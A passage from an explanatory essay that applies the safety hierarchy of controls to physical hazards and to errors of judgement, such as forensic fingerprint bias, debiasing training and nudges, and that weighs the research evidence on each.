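Workers can bypass a physical safeguard, such as an interlock switch that stops a machine when someone opens its guard, just as they can ignore a rule. A survey by the German federation of accident insurers, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), estimated that workers had bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, temporarily or permanently. They often have a practical reason, such as needing to see the tool while setting up a job. A reminder doesn't remove that reason, but a window in the guard would, as would a slow setting that lets the machine run safely with the guard open.

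Alarms can fail when there are too many of them. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive's 1997 report on the accident. An engineer who assumes that an operator will miss one alarm in ten has usually imagined a single alarm on a quiet shift. Each added alarm makes the others harder to notice, even if it looks like extra protection when someone adds it.

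A substitute can be harmful in a way that nobody checked. When manufacturers phased out the solvent dichloromethane in brake cleaner for environmental reasons, some replaced it with n-hexane, which damages nerves. In 2001, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported cases of nerve damage among Californian car mechanics. Chemists often know a lot about the dangers of an old substance and little about its replacement, so the replacement can look safer only because it has been tested less. A company should compare the two substances on every serious hazard and treat missing data as a reason to test.

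People may also take more risks once they feel protected, which psychologists call risk compensation. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved Safety through Improved Technical Measures?*, studied a Munich taxi fleet in which only some cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars had no fewer accidents than the rest, and their drivers drove more aggressively.

This doesn't happen with every safeguard. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that seat belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. This is possibly because drivers can feel better brakes working and use them to go faster, but don't notice a belt doing anything until a crash. Risk compensation is therefore a reason to watch how people behave after a change, but it is a poor general argument against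 safeguards, because people would have to become much more reckless to cancel the benefit of a good one.

Finally, people can lose a skill when equipment does the task for them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. But if the doctors did lose skill, a hospital that judged the software only by examinations that used it would not detect the loss.

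The signs of too much trust in equipment are easiest to find on the shop floor. Tests are overdue, a bypass key has stayed in its lock for months, or operators silence an alarm without looking at it. Another sign is that nobody on the shift can say what to do if the automatic system stops.

### Does the ranking undervalue organisational measures?

Some researchers think the grading in the hospital studies is unfair to good work. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, examined 42 safety measures planned by clinical teams at four British hospitals. The teams had learned to look for hazards before anyone was harmed. By NIOSH's definitions, 35 of the measures were administrative, 6 were engineering controls and 1 was a substitution.

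Only 3 of the 35 administrative measures were training. The others included a trolley that kept sepsis treatment equipment in one place, less noise during important tasks, and more hours for a pharmacist on the ward. Liberati and colleagues object that the label "weak" covers all of these and ignores how well each one is designed. A lecture and a realistic team simulation both count as training, though their effects can be very different.

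They also argue that a measure has to fit the hazard. If clinicians don't know how to do a procedure, teaching them may help more than new equipment. A measure also works only if the hospital adopts it and keeps it going, which depends on support from managers and respected clinicians. The hierarchy doesn't cover how to win that support.

Part of the problem is how the changes were classified. A trolley and a quieter room are physical changes that help every clinician on the ward, so they arguably belong among the engineering controls. If so, the count understates how well these teams chose. Supporters of the ranking can also accept that a well-designed administrative control will often beat a poorly designed engineering control, as Occupational Health & Safety's *The Administrative Hierarchy of Controls* says. That is a reason to design the engineering control properly, since a fair test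 compares good versions of both.

Lan (2025) argues in *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* that every level of the hierarchy can help to prevent errors, but people cannot be expected to make up for weak systems. This is persuasive where a better system is available. A hospital can design connectors that don't fit the wrong tube, and teamwork training, however extensive, doesn't justify keeping the old ones. The argument is less persuasive for recognising sepsis early, which depends on someone noticing that a patient looks worse than they did an hour ago.

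Liberati and colleagues did not measure whether the 42 measures reduced harm, so their study cannot show that the administrative ones worked better than their rank implies. They conclude that applying the hierarchy straightforwardly adds little in hospitals. That seems too strong, although they are right about grading. The ranking is useful for deciding which options to consider first, but a hospital shouldn't judge a finished plan only by the category of each measure. (Peerally, one of the three, later used a similar scale to grade the national recommendations.)

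Occupational Health & Safety proposes a ranking for when only organisational measures are available: warnings first, then forms and checklists, work practices such as job rotation, written procedures, and finally training. The ranking extends the hierarchy's usual reasoning, but the proposal includes no measurements. Warnings can also fail when there are too many of them, as they did for the operators at Milford Haven.

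### When training is the right choice

Engineered safeguards need people who understand them, as an accident at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, showed. In December 2005 a petrol tank there overflowed and the vapour exploded, much as in the imaginary tank's worst case. The Buncefield tank had a level gauge and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling, but both failed.

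According to the British regulators' report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the gauge had stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before the accident. The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position. The people who installed and operated the switch did not understand what the padlock was for and left it off. Someone had to teach the staff how the switch worked, because testing it more often would not have solved this problem. A better design would have made the padlock unnecessary, but the depot had to operate the switch already installed.

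Training is also the right choice for events that no designer provided for. In 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The designers had considered losing all three so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. The pilots, with help from an off-duty training captain, steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines. The aircraft crashed on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

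The crew had no procedure to practise, but they could use their general understanding of how the aircraft flew and their experience of working as a team. This suggests that training for the unexpected should cover more than a list of known emergencies. The case also shows that engineers should stop relying on skill once they know enough about a hazard to design against it. After learning that one engine failure could drain all three hydraulic systems, they added a valve to keep some of the fluid in.

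Employers also need training while they are building a better safeguard. Suppose a machine injures 10 workers a year, a course would cut that to 7, and a guard would cut it to 2 but will take two years to arrive. The course prevents 6 injuries in the meantime. But managers may relax once the course is running and let the guard arrive late. Each year of extra delay leads to 5 more injuries, the difference between 7 and 2, so the course does more harm than good if it delays the guard by more than about 14 months. A fixed delivery date and a budget for the guard make a delay less likely.

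### What makes training work

Training works better when people practise. *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (Burke et al., 2006) combined 95 studies with about 21,000 workers and ranked courses by how engaging they were, meaning how much the learner had to do. Lectures, videos and pamphlets ranked lowest, courses with feedback ranked in the middle, and hands-on practice and simulation ranked highest. The most engaging courses were about three times as effective at improving knowledge and skills as the least engaging, and more engaging courses were also associated with fewer accidents and illnesses.

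Most of these comparisons were between courses in different studies. Employers who pay for simulators may also have better supervisors or newer machines, so the teaching method may not explain the whole difference.

*The Dread Factor* (Burke et al., 2011) later narrowed the claim, finding that engaging training had a large advantage for severe hazards, such as fires and explosions, but a small one for minor hazards. An employer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on practice for the dangerous jobs and accept a short talk for the others.

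*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Training* (Robson and colleagues, 2012) considered only randomised trials. It found strong evidence that training changes what workers do, but not enough evidence that it reduces injuries or illness. It also could not confirm that a single highly engaging session changes behaviour more than a less engaging one. The review by Dyreborg and colleagues also found little evidence for training alone.

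A good course for the imaginary tank would have operators respond to a high-level alarm on a simulated control panel. In some runs the gauge would stick, as it did at Buncefield, to teach them to doubt a reading that stays flat while the pump is running. The plant would repeat the exercise, since operators may go years without a real overfill, and would test them some months after the course instead of at the end of it.

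### Questions for auditing a set of safeguards

1. Which higher-ranked options did the organisation reject, and are the reasons still true?
2. Did anyone with power over design and purchasing take part in the decision?
3. How many of the actions after recent incidents only ask people to take more care?
4. What does each safeguard require someone to do, how often, and what happens if that person forgets?
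5. When did someone last test each safeguard, and which ones have workers bypassed today, and why?
6. What new hazard does each substitute bring, and who is exposed to it?
7. Have people worked faster or taken more risks since the safeguard arrived?
8. Could the staff cope if the equipment stopped, and when did they last practise?
9. If training is a temporary measure, when will the permanent one arrive, and who is paying for it?

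## Applying the ranking to errors of judgement

Engineers devised the ranking for hazards that injure people, but an organisation can also use it to reduce errors of judgement. The harm is then a biased judgement, meaning one that departs systematically from an objective standard such as the rules of probability. The hazard is whatever provokes the bias, such as irrelevant information, evidence presented in a leading order, or an anchor, which is a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. For example, people asked "Will this take more or less than 12 months?" tend to give an estimate too close to 12.

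A manager can teach people to resist an anchor, or arrange the work so that they make their estimates without seeing one. According to the ranking, the manager should try rearranging the work first.

### Changing the person or the setting

Debiasing is any attempt to reduce systematic errors of judgement. In *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (2015), Soll, Milkman and Payne divide the methods into those that modify the person and those that modify the environment. They build on the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1982 distinction between biases that come from the person and biases that come from the task.

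Saving for retirement is one example. Many people think that savings grow in a straight line, so they start too late. A teacher can modify the person by explaining compound interest, or the rule that money earning X per cent a year doubles in about 72/X years. An employer can modify the environment by showing staff a graph of how their savings would grow, or by offering a plan that raises contributions only out of future pay rises, so that nobody's current pay falls.

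The graph and the plan both change the setting, but they depend on people to different degrees. An employee has to look at the graph and draw the right conclusion, much as an operator has to respond to an alarm. The plan continues by itself once the employee has decided to join. So knowing that a remedy changes the setting isn't enough to rank it.

In 1998, Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman described how organisations make up for their members' faulty thinking, and called such practices "cognitive repairs". Chicago Booth's *Not Beyond Repair* gives several of their examples. Toyota taught workers to ask "why?" five times before they settled on the cause of a fault. On Wall Street, traders warn each other not to confuse brains with a bull market. Motorola barred people who had evaluated one product from joining the team for a similar one, but brought them in later to review the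 new team's work.

The traders' slogan is a warning, which works only if a trader remembers it during a profitable week. Motorola's rule changes what the team hears while it is forming its opinion, and the company still benefits from the veterans' knowledge afterwards.

Heath and his colleagues nevertheless expected many of the best repairs to be simple, specific to one occupation, and invented by the people who do the work. This conflicts somewhat with the ranking, which places slogans near the bottom. They argue mostly that such repairs are more likely to be adopted, since staff may resent a procedure that outsiders impose. A slogan that traders repeat can do more good than a statistical method that nobody uses, although traders can't use it to work out how much of last year's profit was luck.

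### A fingerprint examiner who hears about a confession

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print and decides whether the same finger made both. Marks are often smudged or incomplete, so the decision can be difficult. If a detective mentions that the suspect has confessed, a doubtful resemblance could look convincing, even though the confession contains no information about the ridges.

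A laboratory could respond at every level of the ranking:

| What the laboratory does | Closest level | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the confession from the examiner | Elimination | Remove it from every file, and stop detectives from mentioning it |
| Sends the suspect's print unlabelled among several others | Substitution | Find suitable prints for each case |
| Uses software that opens the file only after the examiner enters a conclusion | Engineering control | Keep the lock in place |
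| Tells examiners to record a conclusion before they open the file | Administrative control | Follow the rule in every case |
| Requires a checklist | Administrative control | Complete it honestly |
| Teaches examiners about bias | Administrative control | Notice the influence and correct for it |
| Asks examiners to ignore what they have heard | Protective equipment | Make the effort every time |

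These matches are loose, but the last column shows the same pattern as it did for the chemical tank, with the work moving from the person under pressure to someone who can do it in advance.

Delaying an examiner's access to the file achieves little by itself, because an examiner who is still undecided can be influenced as easily later as earlier. The delay is useful if the examiner records a conclusion before opening the file, because any later change is then visible.

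A checklist mainly prevents forgetting, which is not the problem here. It could still include items on whether the examiner marked the features of the crime-scene mark before seeing the suspect's print, and whether anyone had talked about the case.

Even after elimination, an examiner who receives a single suspect's print can guess that the police have a reason to suspect that person. The unlabelled set of prints removes this hint but takes some extra time.

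### The experiments on context

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reports a test of five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. Each had agreed to be tested within the following year but did not know when. A colleague then gave each examiner a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who did not know about the study, had confirmed that all the pairs matched.

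The colleague said the pair came from a notorious mistake. In 2004 the FBI had matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with them. The examiners therefore expected a non-match, though they had also been told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now said that prints they had earlier matched did not match, one could not decide, and only one gave the same answer as before.

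The study had no control trials in which examiners saw old pairs again without the story. Some would have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners reached a different conclusion about the same prints roughly 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least four of five would change is about 0.05 per cent. If these pairs were hard enough to raise the rate to 30 per cent, the chance would still be only about 3 per cent. The story therefore probably influenced the examiners, but few examiners ever hear anything so suggestive.

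*An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science* (Charlton, 2011) describes a second experiment, which had controls and used more ordinary information. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, four that they had called matches and four that they had excluded. Half of the pairs came with no background information. For the other half, the examiners heard something that contradicted their earlier decision, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

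| Earlier decision | Information given | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 1 of 12 |
| Match | Suggests the suspect is innocent | 4 of 12 |
| Exclusion | None | 1 of 12 |
| Exclusion | Suggests the suspect is guilty | 0 of 12 |

Examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions with a story and 2 of 24 without one. If the stories had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about one time in three. One examiner made three of the six changes. Reliably detecting a real difference between 8 and 17 per cent would take about 240 decisions in each condition, ten times as many as there were, so Charlton's description of the data as statistically powerful is hard to accept.

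The result for confessions is more surprising, because no examiner in this experiment who heard incriminating information changed an exclusion to a match. All four changes made after hearing a story went the other way. By contrast, Charlton concludes that information such as a confession can sway examiners, and *Cognitive Bias and Its Impact on Expert Witnesses and the Court* lists being told of a confession among proven influences on experts. Charlton suggests that examiners need less evidence to exclude a suspect than to identify one, which would explain the direction of the changes. Twelve trials are also too few to rule out an effect, since the result is compatible with a true rate of about one in five.

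Some evidence suggests that context can influence people towards a match, but it comes from novices. Dror and colleagues report that university students declared more matches when they saw the prints in an emotional context, though only when the prints were ambiguous. In Charlton's experiment, too, five of the six changes involved difficult pairs. A laboratory that lacks the resources to protect every comparison could therefore start with the unclear marks, provided the examiner rates their clarity before hearing about the case.

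Context can also make examiners more cautious. In an experiment on verification, in which a second examiner checks the first one's work, examiners under biasing conditions reached fewer definite conclusions, and fewer wrong ones, than the control group. This is reassuring about false matches, but an examiner who avoids definite conclusions may also miss true matches.

Verification has the same weakness as the tank's two safeguards that shared a sensor. Suppose an examiner wrongly declares a match for one non-matching pair in 100. If a second, equally good examiner works independently, both will be wrong for one pair in 10,000. If the second knows the first's conclusion and simply adopts it half the time, both will be wrong for about one pair in 200. Several experts verified the false match to Mayfield.

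### Staged disclosure

Itiel Dror, William Thompson and others set out a procedure called linear sequential unmasking in 2015. The examiner works from the crime-scene mark to the suspect's print, with limits on going back. Combined with a case manager who controls the file, it runs like this:

1. The case manager removes whatever the comparison does not need, including the confession.
2. The examiner studies the crime-scene mark alone, and records its features and how clear they are.
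3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. If the comparison changes the examiner's view of the mark, the examiner keeps the original record and notes what changed and why. The procedure limits how much can change.
5. The examiner records a conclusion before learning anything else about the case.

Even without a confession, a suspect's print can suggest features in a blurred mark, and the second step guards against this. The US Justice Department's Inspector General reported in 2006 that FBI examiners in the Mayfield case had begun to find details in the mark that actually came from Mayfield's print. Charlton also had examiners count the features in marks with and without a comparison print beside them. The comparison print affected the counts, for some marks more than others.

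The examiner needs the suspect's print, so this hazard cannot be eliminated. But the examiner doesn't need the print while studying the mark, so separating the two in time is enough. Haddon's list of strategies for physical injury includes the same idea.

A later version extends the procedure to decisions that involve no comparison, such as how to interpret a crime scene. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned it into a worksheet for laboratories. They point out that the order of information affects decisions even when all of it is relevant. Users rate how strongly each item could bias the examiner and how objective and relevant it is. Objective and relevant items with little power to bias go first.

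The two experiments on examiners support staged disclosure indirectly, by suggesting that context can change a conclusion, but neither tested it. The procedure takes time and staff, and a laboratory with only one examiner has nobody to act as case manager. Such a laboratory could use software for the later steps, but someone would still have to decide what goes into the file.

### Doing the same with another decision

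Suppose an engineer has to estimate the cost of repairing a bridge, and the client has written that it hopes to pay $2 million. The firm could work through the problem in this order:

1. **List what the engineer sees before making the estimate.** Here it is the drawings, an inspection report and the client's email.
2. **Find out what provokes the error.** The firm could give the same drawings to two groups of engineers and show the email to only one. If that group's estimates average $2.1 million and the other group's $2.6 million, the email is probably acting as an anchor. To learn which group is closer, the firm has to compare old estimates with what the jobs finally cost.
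3. **Ask whether the engineer needs the information for this judgement.** Nobody needs the client's hopes to work out what steel and labour will cost. A colleague can pass on the work that the client wants and leave out the price.
4. **If the information is needed later, get a judgement on record first.** The engineer will need the price when deciding what to cut from the design. By then the estimate is already in the file.
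5. **If the information has already reached the engineer, bring in somebody who hasn't seen it.** Soll and colleagues recommend averaging separate estimates, which helps when some are too high and others too low. If both engineers have read the email, both will probably be too low, and the average will keep most of the error.
6. **Use checklists and training for what remains.** A checklist could ask for three reasons why the job might cost more than expected.

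The third step matters most, since people often receive information only because somebody put it in the same email. It is also easy to get wrong. The engineer might infer from the price that the client wants a temporary repair, in which case the firm should state that directly.

### Where the parallel is weak

Wrong judgements are usually harder to notice than injuries. Courts rarely learn for certain who left a mark, so a laboratory can't count its errors as a factory counts its injuries. The FBI discovered the Mayfield error only through exceptional circumstances. This makes every safeguard hard to evaluate, including staged disclosure. A laboratory's best option is probably to slip pairs with known answers into ordinary casework without telling the examiners.

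People also have trouble seeing bias in themselves, even when they recognise it in others. Dharanikota, Howie and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Judgements Using a Distributed Cognition Approach*, use this as an argument for changing the system around the person. A trained examiner has to notice a risk of bias before applying a lesson about it, and that risk is harder to see than an unguarded drop. Soll and colleagues note that weather forecasters learn to judge probabilities well because they get prompt feedback, but examiners seldom find out whether they were right. Both problems are good reasons to prefer a redesign to training, though they also make it harder to tell whether the redesign worked.

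The supposed hazard may also be useful. A toxic liquid is toxic to everyone on the site, but a confession is irrelevant to the examiner and important to the court. The court's use of it is the main reason to keep it from the examiner. Suppose other evidence puts the odds that the suspect left the mark at 1 to 1,000. A confession is 10 times as likely if the suspect did leave it, and the resemblance between the prints is 100 times as likely. If the two are independent,

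1/1,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,

which is an even chance. If the examiner lets the confession raise the weight of the resemblance from 100 to 1,000, and the court then counts the confession as well, the odds become 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. The examiner's own opinion might be more accurate with the confession than without it, yet the court would be badly misled.

That argument applies only when someone else combines the evidence later. Doctors who decide on treatment have to combine the evidence themselves, so withholding the patient's history from them would be foolish. They could still read an X-ray once without the history and once with it.

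A redesign can also create errors. An examiner who has recorded a first opinion may defend it when better evidence arrives. A case manager may withhold information the examiner needs, such as the fact that the mark came from a curved surface that would distort it. Klayman warns that an organisation's intervention can make problems much worse, and bias increased in 2 of the 100 tests that Dharanikota and colleagues collected. An engineer who replaces a flammable solvent may also introduce a new hazard, but a fire or pressure hazard is easier to find than a new bias.

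Finally, the designer has to know which way to steer people. A guardrail suits everyone on a tank car's platform because nobody wants to fall off, but people's judgements err in different directions. Soll and colleagues point out that asking people to think of reasons against their view helps the overconfident majority but can make an underconfident person's judgement worse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) includes this requirement in its definition of choice architecture, another name for redesigning a decision. Someone has to identify the less biased option and then make it easier to choose.

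An employer that enrols all its staff in a savings plan has to be right that saving more is better for them, and for someone with expensive debts it may not be. A case manager who withholds a confession from a fingerprint examiner needs to know only that the comparison doesn't depend on it, not whether the prints match. Redesigns that remove a source of error are therefore safer than those that favour a particular answer, at least when the designer is unsure of the answer.

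The designer may also have other motives. Soll and colleagues advise organisations to favour modifying the person when the designer's competence or goodwill is in doubt. A police officer who decides what an examiner may see could withhold a fact that is inconvenient for the investigation as easily as a confession. The case manager should therefore be independent of the investigation, keep a list of everything withheld, and let the defence read it.

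## What debiasing studies show about training and redesign

Keeping a confession from a fingerprint examiner is a sensible precaution, but neither experiment on examiners compared it with a course on bias. Other researchers have tested many debiasing courses and many redesigned decisions. If the hierarchy of controls applies to judgement as it does to machines, the redesigns should work clearly better. The evidence slightly favours redesign, but some of the courses worked better than we would expect from the hierarchy.

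### A game and a video

Early attempts to train people out of their biases mostly failed. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, later paid for computer games and videos that taught people about six biases common in intelligence analysis. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues tested two of the games against two of the videos on volunteers in Pittsburgh.

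The first experiment, which 243 people completed, covered three biases:

- the bias blind spot, which is seeing oneself as less biased than one's peers;
- confirmation bias, which is looking for evidence that supports what one already believes;
- the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining what people do by their character when their situation explains it better.

The second, with 238 people, covered anchoring, representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and social projection (assuming other people think and feel as one does).

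The first game is a detective story in which the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions prone to the biases. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased those decisions were and answers practice questions. The game takes about an hour. The half-hour video explains the same biases with acted examples and advice but includes no practice. Everyone took a bias test before the training, another immediately afterwards and a third online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

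| Training | Fall in bias score straight afterwards | Fall after 8 or 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for an hour or less of training. Straight after the first experiment, the people who had watched the video were better than the game players at recognising biases and telling them apart, scoring 69 out of 100 compared with 59. But the game players showed less bias themselves, so an organisation that used a quiz on the content to choose between the two would have picked the less effective one.

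Training reduced some of the six biases more than others. Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations. A d of 1 would bring someone with average bias down to the level of the least biased sixth. Twelve weeks after the second game, d was 1.05 for representativeness but only 0.54 for social projection. For anchoring it was 0.63, but Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, consider that result meaningless because scores on the anchoring test's questions were so poorly correlated with one another. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training for anchoring, a bias that redesign can often address simply by removing the number people anchor on.

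The percentages are hard to interpret because Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, and people who take three similar tests may improve through practice alone. Korteling and colleagues summarise a later study of five such games in which some volunteers watched a video unrelated to bias. These volunteers too were less biased eight weeks later than straight after the video, but they improved less than the game players, so practice probably explains only part of the effect.

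The game's advantage over the video is also hard to interpret, because the game took twice as long. Morewedge and colleagues think practice and personal feedback made the difference, which fits what Burke and colleagues found about safety courses, but they say more research is needed to establish the cause. Some members of Morewedge's team had also helped to make the games, but the team declared its sample sizes to the sponsor in advance, and independent analysts confirmed the results.

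### From the test to a real decision

A lower score on a bias test is useful only if it lasts and people decide better even when nobody has mentioned bias. Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that followed people for at least two weeks or measured transfer, meaning better decisions in a situation unlike the training. They screened 52 studies and kept 12 papers. Eleven covered games or videos, mostly about the same few biases, and only one tested transfer properly.

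Even among the games, results varied. One game failed to reduce the bias blind spot, although an earlier trial of similar training had succeeded. In one experiment on three games, none did better than the video after 12 weeks. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that debiasing training substantially helps people in real life. Their search was narrow because it left out studies that improved reasoning without calling the problem a cognitive bias, but they are right that a few months of follow-up is short for a skill people are meant to keep.

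*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) is the only test of whether the training carries over to other settings. Students at the business school HEC Paris signed up for a free session with the first detective game. Around the same time, different teachers gave them an unannounced exercise in a regular class. Each student had to decide whether a racing team should start a race on a cold day or withdraw and accept a sure loss. The exercise copied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after a cold-weather launch in 1986.

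The payoffs made racing look attractive. One graph showed the temperatures at races where the engine had failed, which formed no clear pattern on their own. A second graph, with a different scale, showed the temperatures at races without a failure. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's temperature. A student who wanted to race and looked only for evidence supporting that choice could easily stop at the first graph.

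Most students chose to race, which was the worse choice, whether or not they had played the training game. Of the 108 who had not yet played it, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 25, so the game may have changed the decision of about one student in seven.

The journal abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* says that trained students were 19 per cent less likely to choose the worse option, but the abstract of the accepted manuscript says 29 per cent. The 19 per cent figure fits the data, since 13.4 is 19 per cent of 72.2. Korteling and colleagues misread that figure as the share of students who showed any transfer, and dismissed it as too small to be substantial.

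Sellier and colleagues did not randomise the students. Students played the game before or after the exercise depending on which session they had booked, and keen students may have booked early. The trained group scored somewhat higher on a test of reflective thinking, though the game could have caused that. To check whether keenness explained the result, Sellier and colleagues looked only at the 50 students who had played within a day of the exercise, before or after it. Half of the trained students chose to race, compared with 86 per cent of the others. The sample is small, but these two groups probably differed less in keenness, and the gap between them was still larger than in the full sample.

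They also found no significant fading. Among students who had played up to 11 days earlier, 56.8 per cent raced, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who had played more than six weeks earlier. But the second group had only 57 students, too few to tell whether the benefit had stayed the same or mostly disappeared.

A teacher could also have redesigned this decision by plotting all the races on one graph. That would probably have helped many students, but nobody tried it. The teacher would also have had to know beforehand that temperature mattered, which was what the students had to discover. The game's makers didn't know that its players would ever face a decision about a racing car.

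### A semester of practice

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, tested a much longer course. They compared students in a critical thinking class with students in other introductory philosophy classes at the same American university, 397 in all. The critical thinking class taught five rules:

1. A correlation alone doesn't show what caused what.
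2. Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.
3. Money, time and effort that nobody can recover are no reason to continue.
4. Before choosing an option, compare it with the best alternative.
5. Independent events, such as coin flips, don't make up for a run of luck.

The teachers began each rule with an easy case, such as someone who blames acne on one bar of chocolate, and let the students state the rule and commit to it. For the rest of the semester, they gave students harder cases where the rule was less obvious, and mixed them so that students also had to work out which rule applied. A student who rejected the chocolate argument might still accept the same kind of argument about capital punishment. The teacher would then point to the earlier case and let the student notice the inconsistency.

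The class reduced four of the five biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and students still showed the improvement on new questions 16 months later, a much longer period than any of the games studies covered. Bishop and colleagues also checked whether the students had just become more sceptical of everything, which is a danger when most of the rules are about what not to conclude.

The exception was the fifth rule, possibly because it seems to contradict the second. After ten heads in a row, the next ten flips will probably include fewer heads, as the second rule says, but only because five is the usual number. They won't include extra tails to restore the balance. Learning one of these points can easily interfere with learning the other.

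Students chose their own classes, so those who picked critical thinking may have been more ready to learn it, though Bishop and colleagues tested everyone at the start as well as the end. They measured the outcome with a survey of reasoning problems, so the results show that people can retain a rule for more than a year and apply it to new questions, but not that they abandon a failing project at work.

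### What the average redesign achieves

The best-known redesigns of decisions are nudges, which slightly change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. The usual example is a default. In a study cited by Morewedge and colleagues, university staff who received a flu jab appointment they could cancel were 36 per cent more likely to get the jab than staff who received a link to book their own.

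Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and estimated an effect of 0.04, with an interval from zero to 0.14.

Publication bias can make the two figures differ this much. If a nudge has a true effect of 0.1 and researchers test it on 50 people with the nudge and 50 without, the standard error is √(2/50) = 0.2, so a result is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.39. About 7 in 100 such trials will exceed that by chance. If journals publish only those, the published average will be about 0.48, nearly five times the true effect, even if every researcher reports the data honestly. Maier and colleagues used statistical models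 of this kind of selection to estimate the average without it.

Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results go unpublished, so the 0.04 estimate is imprecise. Mertens and colleagues had also found signs of publication bias and calculated that, if it was severe, the average could be as low as 0.08. The dispute is therefore mainly about how severe the bias was.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of this problem by obtaining the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials of letters, forms and messages for government agencies. The records covered 126 randomised trials, including those that had failed, and about 23 million people. On average, these nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about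 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

Like the small effect of a safety law, 1.4 percentage points can be worth having across a large population, especially as a better letter costs almost nothing extra. But the effect is much smaller than what is expected of a machine guard, which would be inadequate if it kept only one or two more hands in a hundred away from the blade.

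Larger reported effects often come from weaker comparisons. Morewedge and colleagues mention a British tax letter with an added sentence saying most people pay on time. The tax office collected 86 per cent of the late payments, compared with 57 per cent the year before. Other changes between the two years could have contributed to the increase.

### Why the average says little about any one redesign

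Both meta-analyses average over measures that have little in common except that someone changed the setting. Suppose one of ten redesigns is a default that raises enrolment by 40 points, and the other nine are reworded letters that do nothing. The average effect is 4 points, so a manager who relied on it would underestimate the default tenfold and expect a benefit from the letters that isn't there. Maier and colleagues similarly caution that effects varied widely in nearly every category they examined, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not.

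The average effect of nudges is even weaker evidence about the effect of hiding a confession from an examiner. Most nudges try to get people to do something, such as save, vote or eat fruit, while a laboratory that hides a confession removes a source of error. In the safety ranking, a reminder in a letter is closer to a warning sign than to a guardrail, so the weak average for nudges partly reflects measures that would already rank near the bottom.

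Dharanikota and colleagues looked only at redesigns meant to reduce bias, and found reported successes for 80 of 100. But they counted any statistically significant difference as a success, however small. Researchers commonly plan studies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Even if all 100 redesigns had worked, studies planned to that standard would have detected about 80 of the effects, and many psychology studies fall short of it. So either the true effects were large or many failures went unpublished.

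The corrected figure of 0.04 can't fairly be compared with the 1.05 from the second detective game, because nobody has applied the same correction to the training studies. Those studies are probably more exposed to the problem it addresses because they are smaller. In the review by Fasolo and colleagues, the average training study had 232 participants and the average redesign study had 2,254. The training studies also mostly counted wrong answers on a test, while many redesign studies counted what people bought, chose or signed up for, which is harder to change.

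### Putting the two side by side

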